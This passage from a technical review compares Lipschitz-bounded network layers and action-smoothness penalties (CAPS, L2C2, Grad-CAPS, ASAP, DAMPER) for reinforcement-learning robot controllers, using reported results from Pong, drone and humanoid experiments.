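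Software usually estimates ‖V‖ with one step of power iteration per update, starting from the vector it reached at the previous update. This takes little compute and is fairly accurate, because the weights change slowly. But an estimate that is slightly too low leaves the norm of W slightly above one, so Prach and Lampert count the method's formal guarantee as only partial unless the iteration runs to convergence. A final certificate still needs the norm check described earlier.

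Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to ℓ∞ errors in policies that imitate demonstrations. They limit the largest sum of absolute values in any row of a weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can enlarge an ℓ∞ error. Computing this sum requires no iteration. SortNet, an architecture whose neurons sort their inputs, also targets ℓ∞ errors.

### Almost-orthogonal layers

Almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layers, which Prach and Lampert introduced, rescale each column of V separately. The layer's matrix is W = VD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries

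Dᵢ = 1 / √(sum over j of |VᵀV|ᵢⱼ).

Entry (i, j) of VᵀV is the dot product of columns i and j. The sum is therefore the squared length of column i plus the size of its overlap with every other column. (The version that Barbara and colleagues print has the square root but lacks the reciprocal, so it would usually lengthen long columns instead of shortening them.)

The proof takes only a few lines. For an input x, let w = Dx. Then

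‖Wx‖² = sum over i and j of wᵢ wⱼ (VᵀV)ᵢⱼ.

Because 2|wᵢwⱼ| ≤ wᵢ² + wⱼ², the right-hand side is at most the sum over i of wᵢ² times the row sum in the formula for Dᵢ. Each term equals xᵢ², so ‖Wx‖² ≤ ‖x‖².

The matrix that stretched its two entries by 3 and 1 has columns at right angles, so they do not overlap. AOL divides the first column by 3 and the second by 1, and both entries then pass through unchanged. When columns overlap, AOL can push the norm below 1. For example, three columns of length 1, spaced 120° apart in a plane, each have a row sum of 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. AOL divides them by √2, and the resulting matrix has a norm of only 0.87. Matrices like this give smaller outputs, which is a disadvantage in training, so the learner tends to end up with nearly orthogonal columns.

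AOL needs no iteration, and it adds no cost after training, because the software can multiply V by D once and store the result.

### Cayley layers

An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves every length. Layers with orthogonal matrices lose nothing when one follows another. The Cayley transform produces such a matrix from an unrestricted square matrix V in two steps:

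A = V − Vᵀ

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix. The first step makes A skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A), so Wᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). Because I − A and I + A commute, WᵀW = I. For example, if the off-diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix A are −½ and ½, W is a rotation by about 53°, with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

Most layers have different numbers of inputs and outputs, so their matrices are not square. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) restates an extension for this case. The extension takes a free square matrix U and a free matrix V, and sets Z = U − Uᵀ + VᵀV. The upper part of W is (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z) and the lower part is −2V(I + Z)⁻¹. With a single column and V = ½, Z is ¼ and the column is (0.6, −0.8), which again has length 1.

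The inverse adds computation to training, especially for policies that take images as input. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, reduced this computation by working with the Fourier transform of the image. This splits a convolution that wraps around at the edges into one small matrix per frequency, so they could apply the Cayley transform to each matrix separately. An image of 84 × 84 pixels still requires 3,612 small inverses per layer.

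Orthogonal matrices do not cure the loss at the activation functions. Suppose the corridor robot should slow down as it gets farther from the line on either side. Its speed then depends on |y|, which a ReLU network can compute as

relu(y) + relu(−y).

The true constant is 1, but each of the two weight matrices has a norm of √2. If the layers cap both norms at 1, the same network computes only |y|/2. Prach and Lampert use a different activation function, MaxMin, which takes two numbers and returns the larger one first. Because it only reorders its inputs, it preserves the length of the vector they form. Given y/√2 and −y/√2, it returns |y|/√2 and −|y|/√2, which a final layer with norm 1 can combine into |y|.

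### Sandwich layers

A Sandwich layer keeps ordinary activation functions such as the ReLU but places them between two matrices and bounds the whole unit. It comes from Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*. The formula is

g(x) = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where σ is any activation function with a slope between 0 and 1. The matrix Ψ is diagonal with positive entries, and it rescales each neuron's input and then reverses the scaling at its output. The matrices A and B, which the software obtains from free matrices by the non-square Cayley transform, satisfy

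AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

With a single neuron, A and B are two numbers whose squares add up to 1, and the layer's slope is at most 2AB. Since 2AB ≤ A² + B², the slope cannot exceed 1.

The general proof uses the slope condition from LipSDP. Let u be the change in the layer's input, h the change in the neurons' outputs, k = Ψh, and w = √2 Bᵀk.

1. The slope condition, with weight ψᵢ² on neuron i, gives ‖k‖² ≤ w·u.
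2. The change in the layer's output is √2 Aᵀk. Because AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, its squared length is 2‖k‖² − ‖w‖².
3. By step 1, this is at most 2w·u − ‖w‖², which equals ‖u‖² − ‖u − w‖² and so cannot exceed ‖u‖².

The proof does not bound the matrices on the two sides of σ separately. For example, if B is the column (1, −1)/√2, A is the column (1, 1)/√2, Ψ is the identity and b is zero, the layer returns relu(y) + relu(−y) = |y| without scaling it down. Its certified bound is 1, although the norms of its two weight matrices multiply to 2.

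As before, the network multiplies by √L at the input and again at the output to set the chosen L. Wang and Manchester proved that a network passes LipSDP's test for a given L exactly when its weights can take this form. Sandwich layers can therefore express every policy of a given shape that LipSDP could certify at L, and ordinary gradient training can search among them. Earlier methods imposed the LipSDP condition as a constraint during training, which became a computational bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons.

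Sandwich layers cannot represent every network that satisfies the Lipschitz bound. For example, the network relu(x) − relu(−x) has a true Lipschitz constant of 1, but LipSDP can only certify a bound of 2, so Sandwich layers with L = 1 cannot reproduce it in that form.

After training, the software can merge neighbouring matrices and store an ordinary network, so Sandwich layers add no overhead in operation. The stored network is best checked by testing LipSDP's matrix condition directly. The squared entries of Ψ are the neuron weights, up to a constant factor, so there is no need to search for them. Multiplying spectral norms is not a suitable check, because the product can far exceed L.

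### How much of the allowance each layer uses

Wang and Manchester tested the layers on a function that jumps between 0 and 1. A network with Lipschitz bound L can only approximate the jump with a ramp, and the best ramp has slope L. A network with a shallower ramp is therefore not using all the slope the bound allows. The table gives the tightness they measured, with L as the upper bound.

| Layer | L = 1 | L = 5 | L = 10 |
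|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 0.772 | 0.452 | 0.479 |
| Cayley | 0.741 | 0.728 | 0.645 |
| Sandwich | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.940 |

Individual layers of all three types reached at least 99% of their own Lipschitz bounds, so the loss in the AOL and Cayley networks came from composing the layers. In the Sandwich network with L = 1, the product of the spectral norms reached 65.9, so limiting that product to 1 would have excluded this network.

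The advantage also appeared in image classification. Wang and Manchester compared networks with 3 million parameters and the same basic design on a standard set of photographs in 100 classes. AOL layers classified 30.4% of the unperturbed images correctly, Cayley layers 48.7% and Sandwich layers 54.2%. A pass through the training data took 18 to 20 seconds for each type, so the better result took almost no extra training time at this size.

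### The Pong comparison

Barbara and colleagues tested all four layer types in reinforcement learning, using policies that played Pong from greyscale images against a built-in opponent. They trained each type with L set to 5, 10, 20, 60 and 100, and added a plain convolutional network without a bound. With four random initializations of each, this made 84 policies. They trained every network with proximal policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm, using the implementation and default settings from the open-source library CleanRL.

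They then perturbed the images with uniform random noise, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks. The attacks used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the perturbation to increase the change in the policy's output and shrinks it back whenever it exceeds ε. The game is not differentiable, so the attacks could not target the score directly. Each policy played 20 games, and the measure of robustness was the smallest ε at which the average score fell below zero.

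Each cell below gives the clean return, followed by the smallest ℓ2 attack that made the policy lose. A dash means the policy lost even without an attack.

| L | Spectral normalization | AOL | Cayley | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20.2 / – | −18.9 / – | 13.6 / 106 | 17.5 / 183 |
| 10 | −19.4 / – | −16.9 / – | 17.8 / 154 | 19.5 / over 200 |
| 20 | −18.7 / – | −9.3 / – | 20.0 / 129 | 20.2 / 99 |
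| 60 | 1.2 / 9.8 | 1.3 / 19.2 | 20.6 / 67 | 20.6 / 58 |
| 100 | 14.8 / 21.3 | 8.9 / 42.3 | 20.4 / 54 | 20.2 / 43 |

The plain network had a clean return of 20.1, and an ℓ2 attack of size 19.5 was enough to defeat it. The Sandwich policy with L = 10 had a clean return about half a point lower but withstood ℓ2 attacks more than ten times as large. It also withstood larger ℓ∞ attacks, up to 2.08 compared with 0.38 for the plain network, although its bound is for the ℓ2 norm. At L = 5, clean return and robustness both fell, perhaps because training had not finished.

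Spectral normalization produced no winning policy at L = 20 or below. Barbara and colleagues suggest that it restricts the network to a small set of very smooth policies, none of which plays well, but smoothness alone cannot explain the failure. The spectrally normalized policies with L = 20 had slopes of at least 6.05 on average, while the Sandwich policies with L = 5, whose slopes cannot exceed 5, still averaged a score of 17.5. Slow training may be part of the cause. Even at L = 60 and 100, the spectrally normalized and AOL policies learned far more slowly than the plain network, and nobody had tuned the training settings for them. More training might narrow the gap.

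The choice between Cayley and Sandwich layers is closer. Sandwich layers did better at L = 5 and 10, but Cayley policies withstood larger ℓ2 attacks at every higher setting.

The attack size needed also depends on how well a policy plays. The policy with spectral normalization and L = 60 won by only about one point on average, so a small disturbance could turn its wins into losses. An attack of 9.8 was enough, half of what the plain network withstood, even though the steepest slope found was 24.7, compared with 738 for the plain network.

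Barbara and colleagues do not state their pixel units. The random noise that defeated the policies had sizes of up to 35, which makes no sense for pixels between 0 and 1, so the units are presumably grey levels from 0 to 255. On the usual stack of four 84 × 84 frames, an error of one grey level at every pixel has an ℓ2 size of 168, about nine times the size of an attack that defeated the plain network.

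The units of L also matter, because Atari networks commonly divide pixel values by 255 before processing them. If L = 10 applies to the rescaled pixels, an attack of 200 grey levels has a size of 0.78 and can move the action scores by at most 7.8. If it applies to grey levels, the limit is 2,000, which is too loose to be useful.

All these robustness figures come from attacks, and a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation. The paper reports no certified radius, which is an ε below which the policy's action provably cannot change. Calculating one requires both L and the margin, which is the gap between the two highest action scores.

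### Spectral normalization on a humanoid robot

Despite its failures in Pong, spectral normalization has worked on a real robot. In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) trained a walking policy for TOCABI, a 1.8 m, 100 kg humanoid. The policy takes 49 numbers as input and sets the torques of 12 leg joints 250 times a second. Its network has only three weight matrices, so its slope can shrink at fewer layers than in a deep network.

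Shin and colleagues normalized all three matrices, using one step of power iteration each time, and multiplied the last by a coefficient of 0.2. This gives the network a certified bound of L = 0.2 if the norms are exact. They wanted to stop the motors from vibrating, and they did not test the robot against worst-case sensor errors.

In simulation, the average change in torque from one step to the next was 27.4 without any smoothing, 18.3 with penalties in the reward and 9.3 with spectral normalization. A penalty on the policy's gradient reached 9.8 but needed 19.0 GB of graphics memory instead of 12.1 GB. Of the coefficients tested for spectral normalization, 0.2 worked best. Torque changes were about twice as large at 0.5 and 1.0, and the policy failed to learn at 0.1.

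On the real robot, the policy without smoothing vibrated and could not walk. The spectrally normalized policy walked without visible vibration, but it followed its commands less accurately than the alternatives. Shin and colleagues measured this error as the squared difference between the commanded and actual velocities. For comparison, the last column gives the error of a robot that does not move, which is the squared command.

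| Command | Reward penalties | Gradient penalty | Spectral normalization | No movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward at 0.25 m/s | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| Turning at 0.4 rad/s | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.160 |
| Forward at 0.1 m/s, turning at 0.2 rad/s | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.050 |

In the combined task, the spectrally normalized policy's error was slightly larger than standing still would have produced. The robot may nonetheless have walked, since a walking body sways with each step and the sway counts as error. The tests also lasted only five seconds each, and the results varied widely. Still, this policy had the largest error for all three commands.

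The formal guarantee is narrower than the paper's derivation suggests. During training, the policy draws each action from a normal distribution whose mean is computed by the network. Spectral normalization bounds how fast that mean can change with the observation. Shin and colleagues also derive a limit on the gradient of the action's log-probability by assuming that actions lie within two standard deviations of the mean. For one joint, this is true about 95% of the time. For 12 independent joints, the whole action lies within that distance of the mean less than 2% of the time. The gradient has no strict limit, because a normally distributed action can fall any distance from the mean. The gradients they measured in training stayed below the predicted limits, probably because the network was less steep than its bound allowed.

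The bound on the mean is the useful one for the robot's controller, but the single step of power iteration leaves even that bound slightly uncertain. It also applies to the network's own inputs and outputs, so a certificate in newton-metres would require the scaling factors for the sensors and torques. The low constant also limits how much errors can build up from step to step through the policy's previous action, which is one of its inputs. If the action is fed back in the same units, each pass multiplies the error by at most 0.2. A persistent sensor error of size ε can then shift the mean action by at most 0.2ε / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25ε, for a given sequence of true states.

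### Normalizing the critic

Actor-critic methods train an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Many papers on spectral normalization in reinforcement learning apply it to the critic. This can stabilize training, but it doesn't bound the policy's Lipschitz constant.

Even a very smooth critic can lead to a policy that jumps. Suppose the corridor robot's critic rates an action a at position y as −y × a. For positions and actions between −1 and 1, its Lipschitz constant is only √2. But the highest-rated action is −1 whenever y is positive and 1 whenever y is negative, so a policy that follows this critic jumps between 1 and −1 at the line, where y = 0.

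In *Effects of Spectral Normalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2022) normalized only the critic of a team of cooperating agents. In a StarCraft benchmark with rare rewards, this gave better and steadier results on two of three maps. In a simpler warehouse task, the agents learned a little faster but reached about the same final performance.

Their paper also contains a formula that would be dangerous in a policy. The formula divides V by the larger of ‖V‖ and k to limit a layer's constant to k, but when ‖V‖ = 10 and k = 0.5, the result has norm 1, twice the intended limit. The correct divisor is the larger of 1 and ‖V‖/k.

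Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, normalized layers in both the actor and the critic. The actor learns from gradients that pass through the critic, and in deep networks these gradients grew until training became unstable. Normalization largely fixed this and made deeper networks worthwhile. However, they left the first and last layers of each network unconstrained, so the policy again has no bound.

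Some methods have no separate actor and choose the action that the value network scores highest. The value network is therefore the policy, and normalizing all its layers would bound the action scores. Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that normalizing every layer hurt performance, but normalizing only the second-to-last layer raised one such method's mean score across 54 Atari games from 779% to 1,073% of the human level.

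This gain had little to do with smoothness. The normalized networks were often no smoother than the originals, and some were steeper. Gogianu and colleagues recovered most of the improvement by changing only the size of the training updates. They also question whether a good value network should be smooth. In Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way loses a point when the ball is close but hardly matters a moment earlier, so nearly identical images can have very different values.

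Lipschitz layers are also useful in networks that help analyse a controller. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses them to impose a chosen global Lipschitz bound on a function that helps prove stability. Here too, the bound covers only the network that contains the layers.

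## Penalizing differences between actions: CAPS and its successors

A smoothness penalty lowers a policy's training score when its actions differ too much but, unlike Lipschitz layers, doesn't restrict which policies training can reach. The best-known penalty is CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), which Mysore and colleagues developed for small drones whose motors could overheat under jittery commands.

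### The CAPS objective

Training normally adjusts the policy to raise J, an estimate of its return. CAPS raises

J − λ_T × T − λ_S × S

instead, where

T = ‖π(oₜ) − π(oₜ₊₁)‖

S = ‖π(oₜ) − π(õ)‖, with õ drawn from a normal distribution around oₜ.

T is the temporal term and S the spatial term, with weights λ_T and λ_S. The software makes the artificial neighbour õ by adding random noise to oₜ, with standard deviation σ chosen to match the expected measurement error.

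For the corridor robot with σ = 5 cm, the gentle policy a = −2y has an average S of 0.08 when the robot is on the line. The steep policy, with a slope of 100, has an average of 0.92, because most neighbours lie more than a centimetre away, where the policy steers hard to one side.

Both terms are added to the policy's training objective rather than to the reward. The learner can only estimate how the network's weights affect the reward, but it can directly compute how they affect the differences between actions, because those differences depend only on the network. The penalty adds no computation after training. However, a policy that always takes the same action makes both terms zero, so large penalty coefficients can produce a policy that hardly reacts to its observations.

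On the one-dimensional tracking task where unpenalized learners behaved like two-valued switches, the CAPS policy came close to the ideal straight line.

### A score for oscillation

To compare controllers with several motors, Mysore and colleagues defined a smoothness score from the frequency spectrum of the commands:

Sm = 2/(n × f_s) × (sum of Mᵢfᵢ over all n frequency components)

Here f_s is the number of commands per second, and Mᵢ is the amplitude of the component with frequency fᵢ. A lower Sm means a smoother signal. If a controller sends 100 commands per second and the spectrum has 50 components, an oscillation of amplitude 0.5 at 50 Hz gives Sm = 0.01, and the same oscillation at 5 Hz gives 0.001. Earlier work looked for peaks in the spectrum, but the networks' signals often had no distinct peak.

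Scores from different papers are hard to compare. For the learning algorithm TD3 on a pendulum task, Mysore and colleagues report an Sm of 0.044, while Ko, Goo and Hong (2026), in *DAMPER*, report 2.3, presumably because they scale the amplitudes differently. A low score can also mean that the robot does very little. One variant of Ko and colleagues' method had a low Sm of 0.053 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but the return fell from 3,078 to 317.

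### Benchmarks and drone flights

Mysore and colleagues first tested CAPS on four simulated tasks with four learning algorithms, training 11 agents for each combination. Sm fell in all 16 combinations, by 6% to 87%. The average return rose with all four algorithms on Ant, a four-legged walker. On the pendulum, it fell by 13% to 29% with three of the four, because the smoother policies took longer to reach the goal.

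The drone policy had to follow a pilot's commanded rotation speeds about three axes. The earlier learned controller, Neuroflight, used a reward carefully engineered for smoothness, but only a handful of its agents were fit to fly. With CAPS, a much simpler reward based on tracking error and a minimum thrust was enough. The table shows the results of live flights. PID is a conventional controller without a neural network.

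| Controller | Tracking error (deg/s) | Current (A) | Sm (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both terms) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

Compared with Neuroflight, CAPS cut the current by 79% and Sm by 96%, but its tracking error was 79% larger. Mysore and colleagues considered an error below 10 deg/s acceptable for flight. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the two controllers had different rewards. The Neuroflight row also describes only the best agent available, while the CAPS row averages ten agents, all of which could fly. The PID controller tracked better than any of the learned controllers and used about a third of Neuroflight's current.

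The temporal term alone gave the best tracking of the three penalties but the roughest commands. The spatial term alone gave smoother commands, but it confined the motor signals to separate bands and tracked worst. The two terms together also transferred best from simulation to the real drone, with Sm growing by a factor of 8, compared with 20 for the temporal term alone and 18 for the spatial term alone.

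### Why not filter the output?

A low-pass filter removes fast changes from a signal and lets slow ones through. For example, the software could send the motor 90% of its previous command plus 10% of the policy's new one. If one bad reading changes the policy's output by 1, the motor command changes by only 0.1. But if the sensor stays wrong, the change grows to 0.65 after ten steps and eventually reaches the full 1. The filter also delays the policy's correct reactions by the same amount.

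Mysore and colleagues object to filtering the actions of a network trained without a filter, because it learned to choose actions that take effect at once. On their tracking task, they tuned several filters for a PID controller and then applied them to the output of a well-trained policy. A median filter and a moving average caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a finite impulse response filter caused a complete loss of control.

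Training with the filter in place creates another problem because the filter has memory. Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* that the robot's next movement then depends on earlier actions that the policy may not observe. This breaks the Markov assumption behind reinforcement learning, which is that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next. Giving the policy a history of past actions restores the assumption but makes the policy's input larger. Mysore and colleagues had some success with this on simple tasks but not on the drone.

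These failures do not rule out all filters. Christmann and colleagues call filtering effective and common in robotics, although the policy's raw output can oscillate even more when a filter is applied to it. *ODE-Based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2025) moves the filter into the network, where each neuron filters its own state and training sets how quickly the neuron responds.

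### Neighbourhoods that follow the motion

Most successors to CAPS try to avoid excessive smoothing. Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, argues that the temporal term links each action to the next along the whole run and so pulls the policy towards a constant action. His method, the locally Lipschitz continuous constraint, replaces both CAPS terms with a comparison between oₜ and a neighbour

õ = oₜ + u × (oₜ₊₁ − oₜ),

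where each sensor reading has its own u, drawn evenly from −1 to 1. If a reading changed by 3 cm during the step, its neighbours lie within 3 cm. Engineers therefore don't have to choose a noise level for every sensor. The penalty is strongest for neighbours close to oₜ and weakest at the edge, which leaves the policy room to change its action between one observation and the next. L2C2 also penalizes differences in the output of the critic, or value function.

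Kobayashi compared the methods on four simulated tasks with noisy observations. Each cell gives the return, followed by the average change between successive actions.

| Task | No penalty | CAPS | L2C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 650 / 0.084 | 240 / 0.026 | 694 / 0.075 |
| Reacher | 14.7 / 0.132 | −1.6 / 0.003 | 15.4 / 0.096 |
| Hopper | 1,562 / 0.157 | 762 / 0.004 | 2,092 / 0.174 |
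| Ant | 2,724 / 0.635 | 911 / 0.002 | 2,763 / 0.531 |

On three of the tasks, the CAPS policies almost stopped changing their actions. Kobayashi took the CAPS weights from its public code without tuning them for these tasks, so the result mainly shows how sensitive CAPS is to its settings. In Christmann and colleagues' benchmark of eight tasks, with nine training runs each, CAPS and L2C2 performed similarly in most cases. But CAPS failed on a lunar landing task, with a return of −117 compared with 170 without a penalty.

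Tying the neighbourhood to the robot's motion is a disadvantage for sensor errors, because they can be just as large when the robot stands still as when it moves. If the robot stands still and its readings are accurate, oₜ₊₁ equals oₜ and the penalty vanishes.

Camera images need another kind of neighbour, because independent noise on each pixel does not resemble a change of light or viewpoint. In *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car*, Cao, Lee and colleagues (2023) created neighbours by changing the image's brightness or contrast, blurring it, adding speckles, or rotating, shifting and scaling it. They also multiplied the penalty by √(speed × reward), with both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty weakens when the car slows for a bend or is doing badly. Without a penalty, the car completed 59% of its runs in simulation, compared with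 87% with a fixed penalty and 95% with the adjustable one. On a real track, it completed 7, 9 and 11 of 15 runs respectively, but 15 runs per method are too few to separate the methods with confidence.

### Steady change instead of little change

CAPS treats a steady turn of the steering wheel like a zigzag with steps of the same size. Grad-CAPS, introduced by Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, penalizes the difference between successive changes:

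‖(aₜ − aₜ₋₁) − (aₜ₊₁ − aₜ)‖

This term is zero when the action changes at a constant rate. Lee and colleagues then divide it by the net displacement, aₜ₊₁ − aₜ₋₁, so that the penalty does not depend on the scale of the actions.

| Two successive changes | Average change (CAPS) | Second difference | Divided by displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15, +10 | 12.5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| +15, −10 | 12.5 | 25 | 5 |
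| +3, +2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| +3, −2 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |

The division fails when an action returns to its earlier value, because the displacement is zero. To keep the penalty finite, the final formula multiplies the second difference by tanh(1/displacement). But for a single action between −1 and 1, the displacement is at most 2, so this factor lies between 0.46 and 1 and hardly corrects for scale. Kwak and Hwang reuse the term in their own method but divide by tanh(displacement), which keeps the correction for small actions.

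In tests with the algorithm SAC, Grad-CAPS preserved return better than CAPS. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the return was 13,060 without a penalty, 10,126 with CAPS and 13,092 with Grad-CAPS. The average change between actions fell by 39% with CAPS but only 10% with Grad-CAPS. On a simulated humanoid, Grad-CAPS reduced the change by 34%, nearly as much as the 39% with CAPS, and raised the return from 7,530 to 8,014.

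The ranking of these methods can depend on the metric. In the humanoid imitation study by Jiang and colleagues, CAPS improved tracking most, while Grad-CAPS suppressed fast oscillations more consistently. With CAPS, only 584 of 4,319 motion clips had less high-frequency activity than with a baseline controller.

Lee and colleagues drop the spatial term, arguing that the temporal term mattered more for smooth actions in the CAPS experiments. The drone flights don't support this, since the spatial term alone gave smoother actions (Sm of 0.37 × 10⁻³) than the temporal term alone (1.10 × 10⁻³). Without a spatial term, the objective doesn't directly address sensor errors.

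The theory behind temporal terms also uses "Lipschitz constant" in an unusual way. Lee and colleagues, like Kwak and Hwang, set the distance between two successive states to 1, however far apart the observations are. Their constant therefore limits how much the action changes per time step, not per unit of observation. If the corridor robot moves 1 mm in a step and its command changes by 0.1, the constant per step can be as small as 0.1, but the policy's slope there is at least 100 per metre.

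### Neighbours from the dynamics

The neighbours in CAPS and L2C2 are synthetic and may include states the robot could never reach. ASAP (Action Smoothing by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States), published by Kwak and Hwang in January 2026, treats two states as similar if both could have followed the same previous state, and it doesn't need to generate these states. A second output of the policy network uses the previous observation to predict the policy's next action. Two penalties are based on the squared difference between the prediction and the action. One adjusts the prediction, and the other pulls the action towards it. Across many runs, the prediction approaches the average action over all the states that could have come next. ASAP also adds the Grad-CAPS term to limit zigzags.

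Kwak and Hwang prove that similar states lie close together if random disturbances are bounded and the next state depends smoothly on them. Their theorem then multiplies the policy's Lipschitz constant by the sensitivity of the dynamics. It assumes that this constant exists but does not limit its size. The neighbourhood also contains only states that the dynamics produce. In a simulator without random disturbances, a given state and action lead to exactly one next state, so next states vary only through randomness in the policy's actions.

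With the algorithm PPO, ASAP lowered Sm by an average of 43.3% across six simulated tasks. On Walker, a two-legged robot, Sm fell from 1.764 to 0.345 and the return rose from 2,654 to 3,128. On Hopper, Sm fell from 1.709 to 0.179, but the return also fell, from 2,902 to 2,691. The average error of a simulated arm reaching for a target fell from 0.90 to 0.62 cm.

### Three faults in L2C2

Kobayashi and Yamanaka (October 2026) concluded in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* that the original L2C2 had barely smoothed policies. They traced this to three faults in its implementation.

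**Distance.** L2C2 measures a neighbour's distance by the largest of its random factors u, ignoring signs. With 30 sensor readings, at least one factor is nearly always close to −1 or 1, so almost every neighbour counts as distant and receives almost the minimum weight. The redesign raises this distance to a power η that grows with the number of readings:

η = (1 − λ/√(λ_min × λ_max)) × number of readings

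Here λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest weights, and λ = λ_min × λ_max/(λ_max − λ_min). If the largest weight is 100 times the smallest, the formula is meant to give an average of ten times the smallest. But it relies on an approximation that is rough at this ratio, and the exact average is only about four times the smallest. The original method's average would have been about 3% above the smallest weight.

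**Comparison of actions.** The original penalty measured the gap between two action distributions by the squared Hellinger distance, which never exceeds 1. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.1, this distance is 0.12 when their means are 0.1 apart, 0.96 when they are 0.5 apart and 0.999996 when they are 1 apart. The curve is almost flat where the policy changes most, so training receives almost no signal to reduce the change. The redesign uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.5, 12.5 and 50 for the same three gaps. It estimates the divergence by drawing actions from one distribution, p, and averaging

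ln(p/q) + q/p − 1,

where q is the other distribution. This expression is never negative, even for a single sample.

**Averaging.** A Lipschitz constant concerns the worst case, but L2C2 averaged the penalty over a batch of data. The redesign replaces the average with

τ × ln(sum of exp(ℓᵢ/τ)),

where ℓᵢ is the weighted penalty for example i and τ is the batch average. If four penalties are 1, 1, 1 and 5, the largest receives 71% of the training pressure instead of 25%.

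Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the redesign on three simulated tasks with two algorithms and 20 training runs each. It produced smoother actions in all six combinations and a higher return in all except Hopper with one of the algorithms. Correcting only one fault brought little benefit, and the new distance mattered least of the three changes.

They also trained a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. After 8,000 of 20,000 training iterations, tracking error was larger with the redesigned penalty than with the other methods. By the end, the error was not significantly different from that of a policy without the penalty, and the joints moved more slowly, used less torque and did less work than without it. The robot also stayed upright under sudden, fast sideways commands that made it fall when it used the unpenalized policy.

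Their diagnosis does not explain L2C2's earlier successes. Kobayashi and Yamanaka suggest that these successes came indirectly, from smoothing the value function. But in the 2022 experiments, switching off the value penalty hardly changed the results.

### Do the refinements help?

Two groups measured Sm for the same methods with SAC, and their results partly conflict.

| Method | Hopper, Kwak and Hwang | Hopper, Ko and colleagues | Walker, Kwak and Hwang | Walker, Ko and colleagues |
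|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.856 | 0.708 | 0.823 | 0.747 |
| CAPS | 0.793 | 0.653 | 0.815 | 0.745 |
| L2C2 | 0.893 | 0.732 | 0.857 | 0.901 |
| Grad-CAPS | 0.588 | 0.494 | 0.612 | 0.585 |
| ASAP | 0.498 | 0.637 | 0.578 | 0.760 |

Both groups found that Grad-CAPS reduced oscillation and that the original L2C2 did not, which supports the redesign. Their results differ on ASAP, which ranked first in its developers' tests but did worse than Grad-CAPS on both tasks in the other group's tests.

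A well-tuned simple penalty may do almost as well as the refinements. Ko and colleagues trained TD3 agents with only a squared temporal penalty, using 20 weights from 0.05 to 1. On three of six tasks, some of these weights gave a higher return and a lower Sm than several of the specialized methods. The comparison favours the simple penalty somewhat, because trying 20 weights on each task made a good result more likely.

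Their own method, DAMPER, also uses only the temporal term but applies it differently in training. When the penalty's update to the network's weights would lower the estimated return, DAMPER removes the part of the update that conflicts with the return. It then rescales the rest relative to the return's own update, so that a weak penalty still has an effect. DAMPER had the lowest Sm in 8 of 12 combinations of task and algorithm. It protects only the estimated return, and only within a single small update, so the real return can still fall. With TD3 on Hopper, Sm dropped from 3.061 to 0.240 and the return from 3,604 to 3,078.

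Smoothing methods may also help less on hardware than in simulation. Christmann and colleagues trained policies with randomized masses, friction and sensor noise, then deployed them on a four-legged robot. The randomization alone made the commands smoother, and in two of the three tasks, several of the smoothing methods did worse than the policy without them.

### Why a small penalty proves no bound

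Kobayashi's derivation starts from a limit on the local Lipschitz constant. That constant is a maximum that takes too much computation to find, so L2C2 instead penalizes an average over sampled neighbours. This average cannot exceed the maximum, so reducing the penalty does not put an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant.

The corridor robot shows how large the gap can be. Suppose we add a narrow spike to the gentle policy a = −2y, changing it only between 3.95 and 4.05 cm to the right of the line, where the command rises linearly to 1 and falls back. A robot that starts 1 cm to the right with an accurate sensor moves to 0.8 cm, 0.64 cm and so on, and never comes near the spike.

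| Quantity | Without spike | With spike |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change between successive commands | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Average spatial term on the line, σ = 2 cm | 0.0319 | 0.0330 |
| Lipschitz constant (per metre) | 2 | 2,162 |
| Movement on the line after a 4 cm sensor error | 0.8 cm left | 10 cm right |

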